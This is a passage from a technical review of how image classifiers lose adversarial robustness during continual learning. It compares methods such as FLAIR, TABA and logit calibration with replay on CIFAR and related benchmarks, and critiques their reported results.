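LwF-MC had by far the smallest changes in slope and curvature and lost the least robustness. EWC is an exception to this pattern, with the largest changes on CIFAR-10 but less robustness lost than with most other methods.

Cho and colleagues describe these values as a loss of flatness, but the measures record only how much the surface changes, so a surface that became flatter would also get a high value. Flatness doesn't guarantee robust accuracy either. A network that confidently classifies every aeroplane as a ship has a very flat surface around aeroplane photos and gets all of them wrong.

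Their plots of the loss surface around individual photos, at the start of a task and after it, are more direct evidence. Their own method, FLAIR, preserved flatness better than iCaRL. They hypothesize that the change in flatness is linked to the lost robustness.

FLAIR also provides a test of this explanation by intervention. It includes a loss term that trains the new network to match how much the old network's outputs changed under attack. On CIFAR-10 without a buffer, adding this term reduced gradient forgetting from 0.964 to 0.582 and Hessian forgetting from 1.139 to 0.665. R-BWT improved from −28.41 to −22.09, and accuracy under PGD rose from 16.60 to 18.42 percent.

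However, clean accuracy also rose, from 40.24 to 43.64 percent. The share of correct answers that stayed correct under PGD hardly changed, from 41 to 42 percent, and under AutoAttack it stayed at 39 percent. The term seems to have helped mostly by preserving old tasks in general. The additional photos the model classified correctly probably came from old tasks, where fewer correct answers stay correct under attack, so there could be a small gain in robustness that the constant share doesn't show. But the experiment doesn't clearly show that the improvement came from preserving the slope and curvature.

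### Weight updates in the directions that hurt most

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, studied changes to the network's weights, not to its inputs. They found that training on a new task tended to change the weights in the directions where the loss on the old task rises fastest. They call this adversarial alignment because it resembles an attack.

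If the old task's loss is at a minimum before the new task starts, its slope there is zero and the increase depends mainly on curvature. For a weight change $\Delta\theta$ in a network with $d$ weights,

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx \frac{1}{2}\;\alpha\;\|\Delta\theta\|^2\;\frac{\text{tr}(H)}{d}$$

$H$ is the Hessian of the old task's loss with respect to the weights, and $\text{tr}(H)/d$ is the loss's average curvature over all directions. The alignment $\alpha$ compares the damage from the actual update with the damage from a random update of the same size, and is 1 when the two are equal.

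For example, suppose a network has 10,000 weight directions, of which 10 have a curvature of 100 and the rest have none. The average curvature is 0.1, so a random step of length 1 raises the loss by about 0.05. If instead a tenth of the step's squared length lies in the 10 steep directions, the loss rises by 5, so $\alpha$ is 100.

The effect was even stronger in real networks. Nearly 10 percent of the new task's update lay in the steepest 0.06 percent of directions, and this alignment increased forgetting about a thousandfold. Peng and colleagues found the effect in a ResNet-18 and two other types of network on the first two tasks of CIFAR-100. It persisted when the old task was classifying photos and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences, so similarity between the tasks' data can't fully explain it.

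The proposed explanation is that the old task influences how the new task changes the weights. The new task's update to a layer and the old task's curvature in that layer both depend on signals that pass through all the other layers. Training on the old task leaves each layer with a few strong directions, which confine both the update and the old task's high-curvature directions to the same small part of the weight space. A single-layer network has no other layers to cause this alignment. In experiments with linear networks, strong alignment appeared as soon as there were two layers.

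The proof covers only linear networks with several layers, and only the first step on a new task whose data are the old data randomly rotated. Peng and colleagues measured the alignment in realistic networks but have not proved why it arises there.

They also tested whether reducing the alignment reduces forgetting. Gradient projection, which removes the parts of an update that would alter the network's responses to old data, lowered the alignment $\alpha$ from about 1,000 to about 100. They then added a second projection, which acts on the signals sent backward through the network. In one comparison, on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks fell from 10.71 to 0.93 points. Update size and average curvature stayed the same or rose, so the lower alignment is a convincing explanation for the improvement.

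This is the best-controlled of these interventions, but it concerns clean accuracy after ordinary training, so its relevance to robustness is an inference. The same formula would apply to the loss on attacked aeroplanes, which has its own steep directions. If these differ from the steep directions for clean aeroplanes, an update could destroy robustness and leave clean accuracy almost intact, as happens with large buffers. Measuring $\alpha$ with the loss on attacked old photos would test this.

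The finding is especially relevant to the task-incremental setting because, in their tests for alignment, Peng and colleagues gave the network a new output layer before each task. Training on new photos therefore couldn't directly lower the scores of old classes, so the damaging changes must have been in the layers that the tasks shared.

### Forgetting within a single task

A network may lose some robustness even while it trains on only one task. Wang and Ding (2025) point out in *Exploring the Forgetting in Adversarial Training* that each epoch of adversarial training uses new attacks, computed against the current weights. The photos and classes stay the same, but the attacked versions keep changing, rather as the data changes across a sequence of tasks.

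Wang and Ding divided training into five stages and saved the attacked photos that the network classified correctly in each stage. When they tested the final network on those photos, average accuracy had fallen from 100 to 89.97 percent on CIFAR-10 and to 75.62 percent on Tiny ImageNet.

The drop is partly a selection effect, because the set includes only photos that the network had classified correctly. Accuracy on such a set can only fall, and photos that the network had misclassified but later got right don't count. On CIFAR-10, the age of the photos made little difference. The final network correctly classified 88.36 percent of those from the first stage and 90.21 percent of those from the last, which looks more like constant fluctuation than a gradual loss of old knowledge. On Tiny ImageNet, however, it got only 58.98 percent of the first-stage photos right, compared with 76 to 82 percent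 for the other stages.

A second experiment shows forgetting more clearly. Wang and Ding saved a full set of attacked photos at the end of each stage, then trained a new network on these sets one after another. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy on the first set fell from 93.30 to 42.24 percent, so a change in the attacks was enough to cause severe forgetting, even without new classes. But this network trained on each fixed set until it converged, which makes overfitting to particular alterations much more likely than in normal adversarial training, where the attacks keep changing.

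Wang and Ding trained the network to copy the outputs of its own earlier versions. This reduced forgetting on CIFAR-10 from 10.03 to 4.28 points in the test with saved photos. The method also reduced robust overfitting, a decline in robust test accuracy late in training. With TRADES, the gap between the best and final accuracy under PGD shrank from 3.28 to 0.58 points. Wang and Ding conjecture that forgetting partly causes robust overfitting.

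Their results with replay make that less certain. Replay raised the best accuracy under AutoAttack only from 47.70 to 47.81 percent, even with room for 500,000 attacked examples, ten times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. Distillation, which copies earlier outputs, raised it to 51.63 percent. If forgetting earlier attacks were the main problem, replaying them should have helped a lot. Distillation may therefore help mainly in some other way, for instance by giving the network softer targets than the plain labels.

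## Choosing and reweighting stored examples

A trainer with a small memory buffer can still choose which photos to store and how much weight to give them relative to new ones. Two groups built defences on these choices but disagree about photos near the decision boundary, where a small change to the pixels changes the network's answer. Bai and colleagues want the network to train on more of these photos, while Mi and colleagues keep them out of the buffer.

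### Blending old and new photos near the boundary

The iCaRL buffer holds the most typical photos of each class. Bai and colleagues argued in 2023 that such photos do little to preserve robustness, because the photos that are easiest to attack contribute most to adversarial training. The old classes also have far fewer training photos than the new ones. As a remedy, Bai and colleagues proposed Task-Aware Boundary Augmentation (TABA), which makes extra training photos from the easily attacked ones.

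In each epoch, TABA notes which photos the network misclassifies under attack. This takes no extra computation, since training runs the attacks anyway. In the next epoch it pairs a hard photo from the buffer, $x_o$, with a hard photo from the new task, $x_n$, and blends both the pixels and the labels:

$$\bar{x} = \lambda x_o + (1-\lambda)x_n, \qquad \bar{y} = \lambda y_o + (1-\lambda)y_n$$

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0.45 and 0.55. With $\lambda$ at 0.48, photos of an aeroplane and a ship blend into a double image labelled "48 percent aeroplane, 52 percent ship". The trainer also attacks the blended photo and adds its classification and distillation losses to the usual ones.

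TABA is a variant of Mixup, an older method that blends random pairs of photos with any weight from 0 to 1. Bai and colleagues compared the two on a ResNet-18 with 2,000 stored photos and five tasks per dataset. Robust replay is their adversarially trained iCaRL without blending. The figures are in percent:

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
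|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust replay | 60.36 | 36.83 | 16.71 | 46.67 | 16.67 | 9.99 |
| With Mixup | 46.96 | 33.11 | 20.36 | 46.58 | 16.86 | 10.03 |
| With TABA | 65.97 | 38.41 | 19.74 | 45.16 | 18.71 | 11.21 |

TABA beat robust replay by 3 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and by about 1 point on CIFAR-100. Mixup was slightly more robust on CIFAR-10 but lost 13 points of clean accuracy. When the CIFAR-100 tasks varied in size, Mixup again scored slightly higher under AutoAttack (11.77 percent to TABA's 11.43), but TABA's clean accuracy was 14 points higher.

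The ablation turns Mixup into TABA one change at a time, on CIFAR-10:

| Version | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 46.96 | 33.11 | 20.36 |
| Only hard photos | 54.84 | 31.09 | 15.45 |
| Also one old and one new photo per pair | 59.61 | 32.18 | 15.87 |
| Also weights from 0.45 to 0.55 | 65.97 | 38.41 | 19.74 |

Only clean accuracy improved at every step, though Bai and colleagues describe each step as an improvement. Restricting Mixup to hard photos, the idea that gave the method its name, lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 5 points. Using the narrow range of weights then recovered about 4 of those points. They didn't test the narrow range with ordinary photos, and that combination might have done better.

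### A failed reimplementation

Cho and colleagues rebuilt TABA and got much worse results. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, it reached 40.48 percent clean accuracy and 18.45 percent under AutoAttack, compared with 57.78 and 25.87 percent for their rebuilt iCaRL. The best value of $\lambda$ was close to 0, where the formula returns the new photo unchanged, and it gave 59.94 and 24.18 percent. They conclude that the blending does harm.

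The comparison between the two values of $\lambda$ is cleaner because the rest of the procedure stays the same. In that comparison, blending lowered robustness by nearly 6 points. But the two groups can't have run quite the same method, because blending raised clean accuracy by almost 6 points over robust replay in the original paper and lowered it by 17 in the reimplementation. Cho and colleagues had neither the code nor the full training details, so they may have missed something important.

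They also tested TABA on other datasets with 2,000 stored photos. Under AutoAttack, it scored below their iCaRL on CIFAR-100 (7.16 against 8.20 percent) and on house numbers (12.03 against 17.13), and about the same on Tiny ImageNet (3.58 against 3.48). Their main CIFAR-10 comparison uses the version without blending. If the comparisons on the other datasets do too, they provide little evidence about the effect of blending.

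Even TABA's published result of 19.74 percent is 6 points below what Cho and colleagues got from their rebuilt baseline, iCaRL alone.

### Shifting the scores of old and new classes

Mi and colleagues start from the gradient argument in the previous section, that attacked photos of new classes push down the scores of old ones. Their anti-forgettable logit calibration subtracts a value $v_i$ from the logit $h_i$ of each class during training:

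$$h^{lc}_i = h_i - v_i, \qquad v_i = -\log\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j} - \alpha_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of photos of class $i$ in the buffer and the current task together, so rare classes get a larger deduction. The deduction applies only during training.

The constant $\alpha_i$, which they set to 3.5, is hard to interpret. If it were the same for every class it would cancel out in the softmax, and they don't specify which classes it applies to. Without it, the adjusted probabilities are simply the original ones $f_i$ weighted by the class counts:

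$$f^{lc}_i = \frac{n_i f_i}{\sum_j n_j f_j}$$

Take the attacked deer photo from the previous section again, with a buffer of 200 photos. During the third task there are 5,000 deer, 5,000 dogs and 50 photos of each old class, so each old class counts a hundredth as much as deer:

| | Probability | Push on logits | Adjusted probability | Adjusted push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer (correct) | 0.3 | +0.7 | 0.59 | +0.41 |
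| Dog | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Four old classes together | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

With the adjustment, training on new photos pushes the old classes' scores down only a fiftieth as hard, while updates from stored photos become stronger. Suppose the network gives a stored aeroplane photo, after an attack, a probability of 0.5 for "aeroplane", 0.1 for the other old classes combined and 0.4 for deer and dogs combined. The adjustment raises the combined probability of deer and dogs to 0.985. Training on this photo then pushes their scores down about two and a half times as hard and pushes the "aeroplane" score up twice as hard.

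Researchers already used this kind of adjustment for datasets in which some classes are much rarer than others. Mi and colleagues also adjust future classes, because their networks have outputs for all ten classes from the start. They give each future class the average deduction of the classes seen so far. If only the old and current classes had deductions, the future classes would gain probability relative to them, and training would push the future classes down harder.

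The adjustment probably goes further than class balance requires. The loss has separate terms for stored and new photos, weighted equally. During the third task, each of the two new classes gets half of the new-photo term and each of the four old classes gets a quarter of the stored-photo term, so the new classes have only a twofold advantage. The adjustment is based on the counts, so it corrects for a hundredfold advantage instead. This protects old classes at the expense of new ones.

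X-DER goes further and masks the old classes entirely on new photos, which amounts to an infinite deduction. Mi and colleagues argue that this leaves the network too little room to learn new tasks.

### Storing photos that resist attack

The second part of their method, robustness-aware experience replay, selects the photos that go into the buffer. PGD attacks each photo in ten steps, and the trainer counts the steps at which the network misclassifies it. The trainer then picks at random among the photos with a count below 5.

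A high count means the photo is close to the boundary or already on the wrong side of it. Mi and colleagues regard such photos as outliers that a network with a small buffer would overfit to. They argue that the other photos represent their class better and are easier to remember.

Both parts are almost free. With 200 stored photos, an epoch took 358 seconds with them and 356 without, according to *Supplementary Materials*.

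### Less forgetting, and a smaller gain in robustness

These are the class-incremental results of Mi and colleagues, without their method before the arrow and with it after. Accuracies are in percent and forgetting is in points:

| Dataset and buffer | Training loss | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Robust forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 200 | Plain | 28.18 → 35.68 | 17.86 → 18.40 | 16.94 → 18.16 | 69.58 → 67.85 |
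| | TRADES | 22.42 → 43.34 | 15.72 → 19.85 | 15.53 → 18.35 | 64.95 → 30.78 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,120 | Plain | 61.88 → 64.34 | 27.28 → 31.31 | 26.69 → 30.49 | 41.66 → 20.46 |
| | TRADES | 20.36 → 39.80 | 16.30 → 23.07 | 16.18 → 21.98 | 72.85 → 41.37 |
| CIFAR-100, 500 | Plain | 11.94 → 24.14 | 5.66 → 7.13 | 5.54 → 6.68 | 38.03 → 25.81 |
| | TRADES | 7.59 → 23.24 | 5.43 → 9.93 | 5.11 → 7.50 | 44.13 → 11.70 |
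| CIFAR-100, 2,000 | Plain | 18.77 → 31.93 | 7.20 → 9.61 | 7.01 → 9.16 | 33.56 → 17.78 |
| | TRADES | 9.50 → 28.73 | 5.35 → 12.75 | 5.01 → 11.02 | 42.08 → 14.56 |

The abstract highlights a 34-point fall in robust forgetting on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and 200 stored photos. Final robust accuracy in the same experiment rose by only 4 points, from 15.72 to 19.85 percent.

As with calibration alone in the previous section, forgetting falls mostly because the tasks were less robust to begin with. By the same estimate, the first four tasks peaked at about 44 percent instead of 68 and ended at about 14 instead of 3. The 11-point gain is useful, but the old tasks are still far from safe. On CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored photos, the old tasks peaked at an estimated 26 percent instead of 43 and ended at about 11 instead of 1.

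The comparison with TRADES also makes the method look better than it is, because TRADES alone did worse than plain adversarial training. With 200 photos, the best result with the method is only 2 points above plain adversarial training under PGD and 1.4 points above it under AutoAttack. With 5,120 photos, TRADES with the method is still less robust than plain adversarial training without it. The improvement over the better baseline is clearer on CIFAR-100, where accuracy under AutoAttack rose from about 7 to 11 percent with 2,000 photos.

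In the task-incremental setting, accuracy under PGD attacks with TRADES rose from 51.33 to 59.41 percent on CIFAR-10 with 200 stored photos, and from 64.36 to 69.25 percent with 5,120. On CIFAR-100 with 500 stored photos, it barely changed, from 26.89 to 27.39 percent.

### Which part of the method helps

The next table combines the ablation in the main paper with a test of the replay rule on its own in *Supplementary Materials*. All the networks used TRADES and 200 stored CIFAR-10 photos:

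| Parts in use | Class-incremental, clean | Class-incremental, PGD | Class-incremental, robust forgetting | Task-incremental, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.42 | 15.72 | 64.95 | 51.33 |
| Replay rule | 18.21 | 15.50 | not given | 59.50 |
| Calibration | 37.88 | 18.58 | 21.77 | 53.64 |
| Calibration and replay rule | 37.45 | 19.81 | 9.61 | 55.71 |
| Both, with the rule for future classes | 43.34 | 19.85 | 30.78 | 59.41 |

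In the class-incremental setting, the calibration accounts for most of the improvement, and the replay rule doesn't help on its own. In the task-incremental setting, the replay rule alone does as well as the complete method. This fits the earlier conclusion that the push on old classes matters much less when the network is given each input's task.

Much of the calibration's benefit comes from the class counts. With $\alpha$ at 0, clean accuracy was 38.85 percent and accuracy under PGD was 17.56 percent, both well above the baseline. Raising $\alpha$ to 7 lowered accuracy under PGD to 13.89 percent, which is worse than no calibration. Mi and colleagues attribute this to the network becoming less able to learn the current task.

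Adding the rule for future classes more than tripled robust forgetting and left class-incremental accuracy under PGD almost unchanged. By the same rough estimate, old tasks end at about 18 percent without the rule and 14 percent with it, while the newest task does much better with it. Someone who cares most about the first tasks might therefore leave the rule out. But forgetting had a spread of 6 to 9 points between runs in the last two rows, so the difference may not be reliable.

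Mi and colleagues also added their method to three existing replay methods, each using plain adversarial training. Accuracy under PGD rose by less than one percentage point in each case, such as from 16.82 to 17.22 percent for X-DER. Clean accuracy rose by 6 to 9 points.

For plain adversarial training with the method and 200 stored photos, the main paper gives a clean accuracy of 35.68 percent, but the supplement's table of replay methods gives 47.70 percent, even though the baselines in the two tables are identical. Accuracy under PGD is about 18 percent in both, so the conclusion about robustness doesn't depend on which clean accuracy figure is right.

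### Harder images and a different network

On Tiny ImageNet, the method hardly helps. *Supplementary Materials* reports that with TRADES and 5,120 stored photos, class-incremental accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 2.21 to 2.79 percent, while forgetting stayed the same. With 200 photos, or one per class by the end, this accuracy rose from 1.92 to 2.05 percent. In the task-incremental setting with 5,120 photos, accuracy under PGD rose from 11.01 to 12.92 percent. These are averages of only two runs.

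The result for a vision transformer is much more impressive. With plain adversarial training and 200 stored CIFAR-10 images, class-incremental accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 17.71 to 30.24 percent. By the usual estimate, final accuracy on old tasks under PGD was about 21 percent instead of 4, and their peak accuracy hardly fell. The transformer with 200 stored images did about as well as the ResNet-18 with 5,120.

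It's unclear why the method adds 12 points to a transformer but only about 1 to a ResNet-18, when the two were almost equally robust without it. The training recipe was designed for transformers, which may partly explain the difference. If another group reproduced the result, it would be the strongest evidence for the method.

### Whether to seek the boundary or avoid it

Kumari, Wang and colleagues also focus on the boundary in *Retrospective Adversarial Replay for Continual Learning* (2022). They alter a stored photo so that its features move towards those of the most similar photo in the new task. Replaying the altered photo is meant to sharpen the boundary between old and new tasks. *Adversarially Diversified Rehearsal Memory (ADRM)* (2024) alters stored photos with FGSM, mainly to keep the network from overfitting them, and also reports better robustness on attacked CIFAR-10 photos.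 Both methods create difficult versions of whichever photos the buffer holds.

The same is true of TABA, in which Bai and colleagues still fill their buffer with the most typical photos of each class and use hard ones only for blending. Mi and colleagues' rule applies to storage, so a trainer could follow both by storing photos that mostly resist attack and then blending the ones that later fail.

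The two groups also use different cutoffs. Suppose PGD first fools the network on a photo at step 7 of 10 and keeps fooling it until the end. TABA would class this as a boundary photo because the attack succeeded. Mi and colleagues would count four successful steps and allow the photo into the buffer.

The evidence is mostly against storing photos near the boundary, and some of it comes from Bai and colleagues themselves. Adding these photos to the buffer gave their worst adversarially trained result under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, as reported earlier. On CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 9.99 to 6.51 percent and clean accuracy from 46.67 to 38.08 percent.

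That doesn't mean that a trainer should avoid the boundary as strictly as Mi and colleagues do. *Supplementary Materials* includes a test of different thresholds for the replay rule, without the calibration:

| Photos allowed into the buffer | Class-incremental, PGD | Task-incremental, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15.72 | 51.33 |
| Attack succeeds at fewer than 10 steps | 15.31 | 59.88 |
| Attack succeeds at fewer than 5 steps | 15.50 | 59.50 |
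| Attack never succeeds | 15.06 | 56.92 |

Excluding only the photos that the network got wrong at all ten steps gave the whole benefit, so that may be the only exclusion worth making. The network probably misclassifies many of these photos even under a weak attack. Also excluding the moderately vulnerable photos made no difference, and keeping only the safest ones was slightly worse, perhaps because they are too similar.

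Results with other selection rules are inconclusive. ASER, which selects photos that help separate old classes from new ones, scored 14.06 percent under PGD, compared with 17.86 percent for random selection. But Mi and colleagues trained it for 20 epochs per task instead of 50. GSS, which selects photos with diverse gradients, scored 16.67 percent.

The evidence on blending is contradictory. The full method helped in the original paper but hurt in the reimplementation, and the original ablation suggests that hard photos were not what helped.

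A proper test would train the same network with the same loss and change only the buffer. One buffer would hold random photos, and each of the others would hold photos from one range of attack counts. Researchers would then report AutoAttack results for each old task. None of the experiments above does this, although it would require no new method, only more training runs.

### Later work

*Leveraging Complementary Embeddings for Replay Selection in Continual Learning with Small Buffers* (2026) chooses photos that together cover the variety of each class, as measured by several feature extractors at once. It reports the largest gains with small buffers. Mi and colleagues want similar coverage from their buffer, so the method would be a natural candidate for adversarial training, but its reported gains are in clean accuracy for ordinary continual learning.

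Other recent work studies a sequence of attacks instead of a sequence of tasks. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) stores only the mean and covariance of each dataset's features, which takes far less space than storing photos. In *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study the case where each new attack comes with only a few examples.

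The most relevant follow-up, *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning* (Kim and Lee, 2025), introduces a new kind of test, in which an attacker uses an older version of the network, from before its latest tasks, to attack the current one. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, FGSM attacks computed on the network as it was after task 9 fooled undefended final networks on 73 to 97 percent of the photos they otherwise classified correctly.

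They then tested TABA and two versions of FLAIR, Cho and colleagues' method. All three lowered the attack's success rate, but it still reached nearly 50 percent. In Cho and colleagues' experiments with 2,000 stored photos, PGD attacks computed on the final network turned about 72 percent of TABA's correct answers into wrong ones, and 53 to 56 percent of FLAIR's. The set-ups differ, but an attacker with an earlier version of the model and the attack that takes the least computation seems to do nearly as well against FLAIR as one with the current model and a stronger attack. Keeping the current weights secret would therefore offer little protection if an earlier version is public.

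## Copying the previous model's behaviour under attack

When training moves on to deer and dogs, the aeroplane photos may no longer be available, but the trainer still has the network that learned to resist attacks on them. A frozen copy of that network can serve as the teacher in distillation, with the new network as the student. Cho and colleagues' method, FLAIR, trains the student to copy how the teacher responds to attacked photos.

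Adding distillation to plain adversarial training has almost no effect without a buffer, probably because the classification loss lowers the old-class scores that distillation is meant to preserve. FLAIR removes most of this conflict by separating the scores of old and new classes.

### The three terms of the loss

For each batch, the trainer runs PGD against the student, then computes a loss with a classification term, a distillation term and a difference term.

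The classification term covers only the new classes, deer and dog. It uses binary cross-entropy, which turns each score $h_i$ into a separate probability, $\sigma(h_i) = 1/(1+e^{-h_i})$, so the probabilities don't have to sum to 1. The gradient with respect to $h_i$ is $\sigma(h_i) - q_i$ for each new class, where $q_i$ is the target, and zero for the aeroplane score. The aeroplane score can still drift, because all classes share features.

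The distillation term covers the old classes. The student and the teacher receive the same attacked photo, and the teacher's probabilities are the student's targets. Suppose an attack on a deer photo has raised the student's probability for the old class "aeroplane" to 0.5, and the teacher gives 0.2. Ordinary training would push the student's value towards 0, but FLAIR pushes it towards 0.2. If the teacher gave 0.6, FLAIR would raise the student's value, even though the photo shows a deer. This preserves the teacher's behaviour but makes the student somewhat worse at the new task.

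The difference term compares how far the attack moves each network's outputs, $\Delta f = f(x_{\text{adv}}) - f(x)$. The full loss is

$$L_{\text{FLAIR}} = \ell_{\text{BCE}}\big(f_t^{\text{new}}(x_{\text{adv}}), y\big) + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{BCE}}\big(f_t^{\text{old}}(x_{\text{adv}}), f_{t-1}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \beta\,D\big(\Delta f_t, \Delta f_{t-1}\big)$$

Here $f_t$ is the student, $f_{t-1}$ is the teacher, and $D$ measures the mismatch between the two differences. Cho and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and $\beta$ to 2. The first task has no teacher, so it uses only the classification term.

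### The link to flatness

The difference term is meant to preserve the flat loss surface that adversarial training creates. In the Taylor expansion from the section on causes, subtracting the clean output leaves only the slope and the curvature. The mismatch between student and teacher is therefore

$$\Delta f_t - \Delta f_{t-1} \approx \big(\nabla f_t(x) - \nabla f_{t-1}(x)\big)^T\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^T\big(H_t(x) - H_{t-1}(x)\big)\,\delta$$

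This is zero if the student keeps the teacher's slope and curvature. The trainer can therefore encourage the student to keep both without computing the Hessian $H$, which has more than nine million entries per class for a CIFAR-10 photo. The term needs only a few more passes through the two networks and no extra attack.

A difference of zero shows only that the two networks respond alike to one perturbation, and their slopes could still differ in every other direction. The perturbations vary over many photos and training steps, which tightens the constraint. If the teacher's output is steep around some photo, the term also trains the student's output to be steep there.

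### Results with and without a buffer

The closest baseline is adversarially trained iCaRL, which distils on clean photos and becomes LwF-MC when there is no buffer. FLAIR+ adds stronger data augmentation. These are the results that Cho and colleagues report for a ResNet-18, in percent, with R-BWT in points:

| Dataset and buffer | Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | R-BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
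| CIFAR-10, none | LwF-MC | 40.24 | 15.85 | 14.77 | −34.05 |
| | FLAIR | 43.64 | 18.42 | 17.02 | −22.09 |
| | FLAIR+ | 44.22 | 22.42 | 20.46 | −24.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 | iCaRL | 57.78 | 27.29 | 25.87 | −13.51 |
| | FLAIR | 63.81 | 30.28 | 27.65 | −12.08 |
| | FLAIR+ | 61.29 | 33.35 | 30.06 | −12.49 |
| CIFAR-100, none | LwF-MC | 27.16 | 8.16 | 6.54 | −19.68 |
| | FLAIR | 28.72 | 11.02 | 8.59 | −15.06 |
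| | FLAIR+ | 29.47 | 13.60 | 10.20 | −14.26 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 | iCaRL | 36.47 | 9.73 | 8.20 | −17.92 |
| | FLAIR | 38.66 | 17.04 | 13.45 | −7.87 |
| | FLAIR+ | 38.04 | 18.03 | 14.43 | −8.43 |
| House numbers, none | LwF-MC | 58.02 | 5.01 | 3.20 | −42.98 |
| | FLAIR | 65.16 | 16.25 | 15.96 | −16.86 |
| | FLAIR+ | 66.26 | 30.04 | 27.21 | −17.53 |
| House numbers, 2,000 | iCaRL | 76.47 | 18.02 | 17.13 | −38.59 |
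| | FLAIR | 80.83 | 31.11 | 29.77 | −1.58 |
| | FLAIR+ | 83.83 | 44.33 | 40.10 | −2.74 |

FLAIR beats this baseline on every measure in all six comparisons. The strongest evidence for copying behaviour under attack comes from the comparison on house numbers without a buffer, where LwF-MC recognises 58 percent of the clean photos but only 5 percent of the attacked ones. FLAIR's clean accuracy is 7 points higher, and its accuracy under PGD is more than three times as high.

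FLAIR+ has an unfair advantage in the table because the baselines don't use the extra augmentation. Cho and colleagues also tested the baselines with it. On CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored photos, it raised iCaRL's accuracy under AutoAttack from 8.20 to 13.61 percent, within a point of FLAIR+. The gap between FLAIR+ and augmented iCaRL is larger on CIFAR-10, at 3.5 points, and on the house-number dataset, at 8 points.

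An adversarially trained version of LUCIR, another replay method with distillation, beat FLAIR on a MobileNetV2 with 2,000 stored CIFAR-10 photos. It scored 29.00 percent under AutoAttack, compared with 27.32 percent for FLAIR and 28.07 percent for FLAIR+. On Tiny ImageNet, FLAIR's accuracy under AutoAttack was nearly double iCaRL's, but both were low, at 6.49 and 3.48 percent.

### Much less forgetting, slightly more robustness

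On CIFAR-10 without a buffer, FLAIR improves R-BWT from −72.36 with plain adversarial training to −22.09. But final accuracy rises only slightly, from 16.30 to 18.42 percent under PGD and from 16.27 to 17.02 percent under AutoAttack.

Both can be true because, as with the invented networks A and B, the final average also depends on how robust each task was when it was new. From the definition of R-BWT,

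$$\text{FAA} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} RA(j,j) + \frac{T-1}{T}\,\text{R-BWT}$$

The first term is the average robust accuracy on each task just after the network learned it. Cho and colleagues don't report it, but rearranging the equation gives it exactly. The calculation for the house numbers assumes that the PGD average weights all tasks equally, as the earlier check suggested:

| Dataset and buffer | Method | Average when new | Effect of later training | Final PGD accuracy |
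|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | Plain | 74.2 | −57.9 | 16.30 |
| | FLAIR | 36.1 | −17.7 | 18.42 |
| | FLAIR+ | 42.1 | −19.7 | 22.42 |
| House numbers, none | Plain | 69.8 | −59.0 | 10.72 |
| | FLAIR | 29.7 | −13.5 | 16.25 |
| | FLAIR+ | 44.1 | −14.0 | 30.04 |
| House numbers, 2,000 | Plain | 67.6 | −45.1 | 22.54 |
| | FLAIR | 32.4 | −1.3 | 31.11 |
| | FLAIR+ | 46.5 | −2.2 | 44.33 |

On CIFAR-10, FLAIR prevents 40 points of later losses, but its tasks are 38 points less robust when first learned, so the net gain is 2 points.

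Later tasks probably account for nearly all of that initial shortfall. The first task has no previous model to copy, so it should start about as robust with FLAIR as with plain adversarial training. If it started at 75 percent, FLAIR's other four tasks averaged 26 percent when first learned. If the last task, ships and trucks, was typical of those four, the first four tasks averaged about 16 percent at the end. Plain adversarial training leaves the first four near zero and the last at about 81 percent. So for someone who cares mainly about aeroplanes, FLAIR is much more useful than its 2-point gain in the average suggests.

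New tasks probably suffer for two reasons. With plain adversarial training, the network forgets the old classes, so on a deer photo it only has to choose between deer and dog. With FLAIR, the old classes "aeroplane" and "bird" remain possible answers, which an attacker can exploit. The distillation term can also keep an old class's score high on photos of new classes such as deer. A task-incremental test would help separate these effects, but Cho and colleagues worked only in the class-incremental setting.

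The gains are larger on the house-number dataset, especially with augmentation. FLAIR+, which adds augmentation, reaches 30.04 percent there without a buffer, nearly three times the score of plain adversarial training. It preserves about as much robustness as FLAIR does, but its tasks are 14 points more robust when first learned. On CIFAR-10, augmentation adds only 6 points at that stage.

With 2,000 stored house-number images, FLAIR forgets almost nothing (its R-BWT is −1.58), but its accuracy on tasks it had just learned averaged only 32 percent.

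### Which parts of FLAIR help

The ablation covers CIFAR-10 without a buffer:

| Parts in use | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | R-BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores only | 22.55 | 11.07 | 9.23 | −53.34 |
| Separate scores and distillation | 40.24 | 16.60 | 15.84 | −28.41 |
| Difference term | 41.16 | 17.57 | 16.24 | −31.21 |
| Augmentation | 19.02 | 16.42 | 16.38 | −72.00 |
| Separate scores, distillation, augmentation | 40.23 | 20.10 | 18.07 | −33.79 |
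| Difference term, augmentation | 43.92 | 21.94 | 19.66 | −25.21 |
| FLAIR | 43.64 | 18.42 | 17.02 | −22.09 |
| FLAIR+ | 44.22 | 22.42 | 20.46 | −24.66 |

Augmentation does not help on its own, probably because the network forgets the old tasks anyway. When it is combined with a method that preserves those tasks, augmentation adds 2 to 3.5 points of accuracy under AutoAttack.

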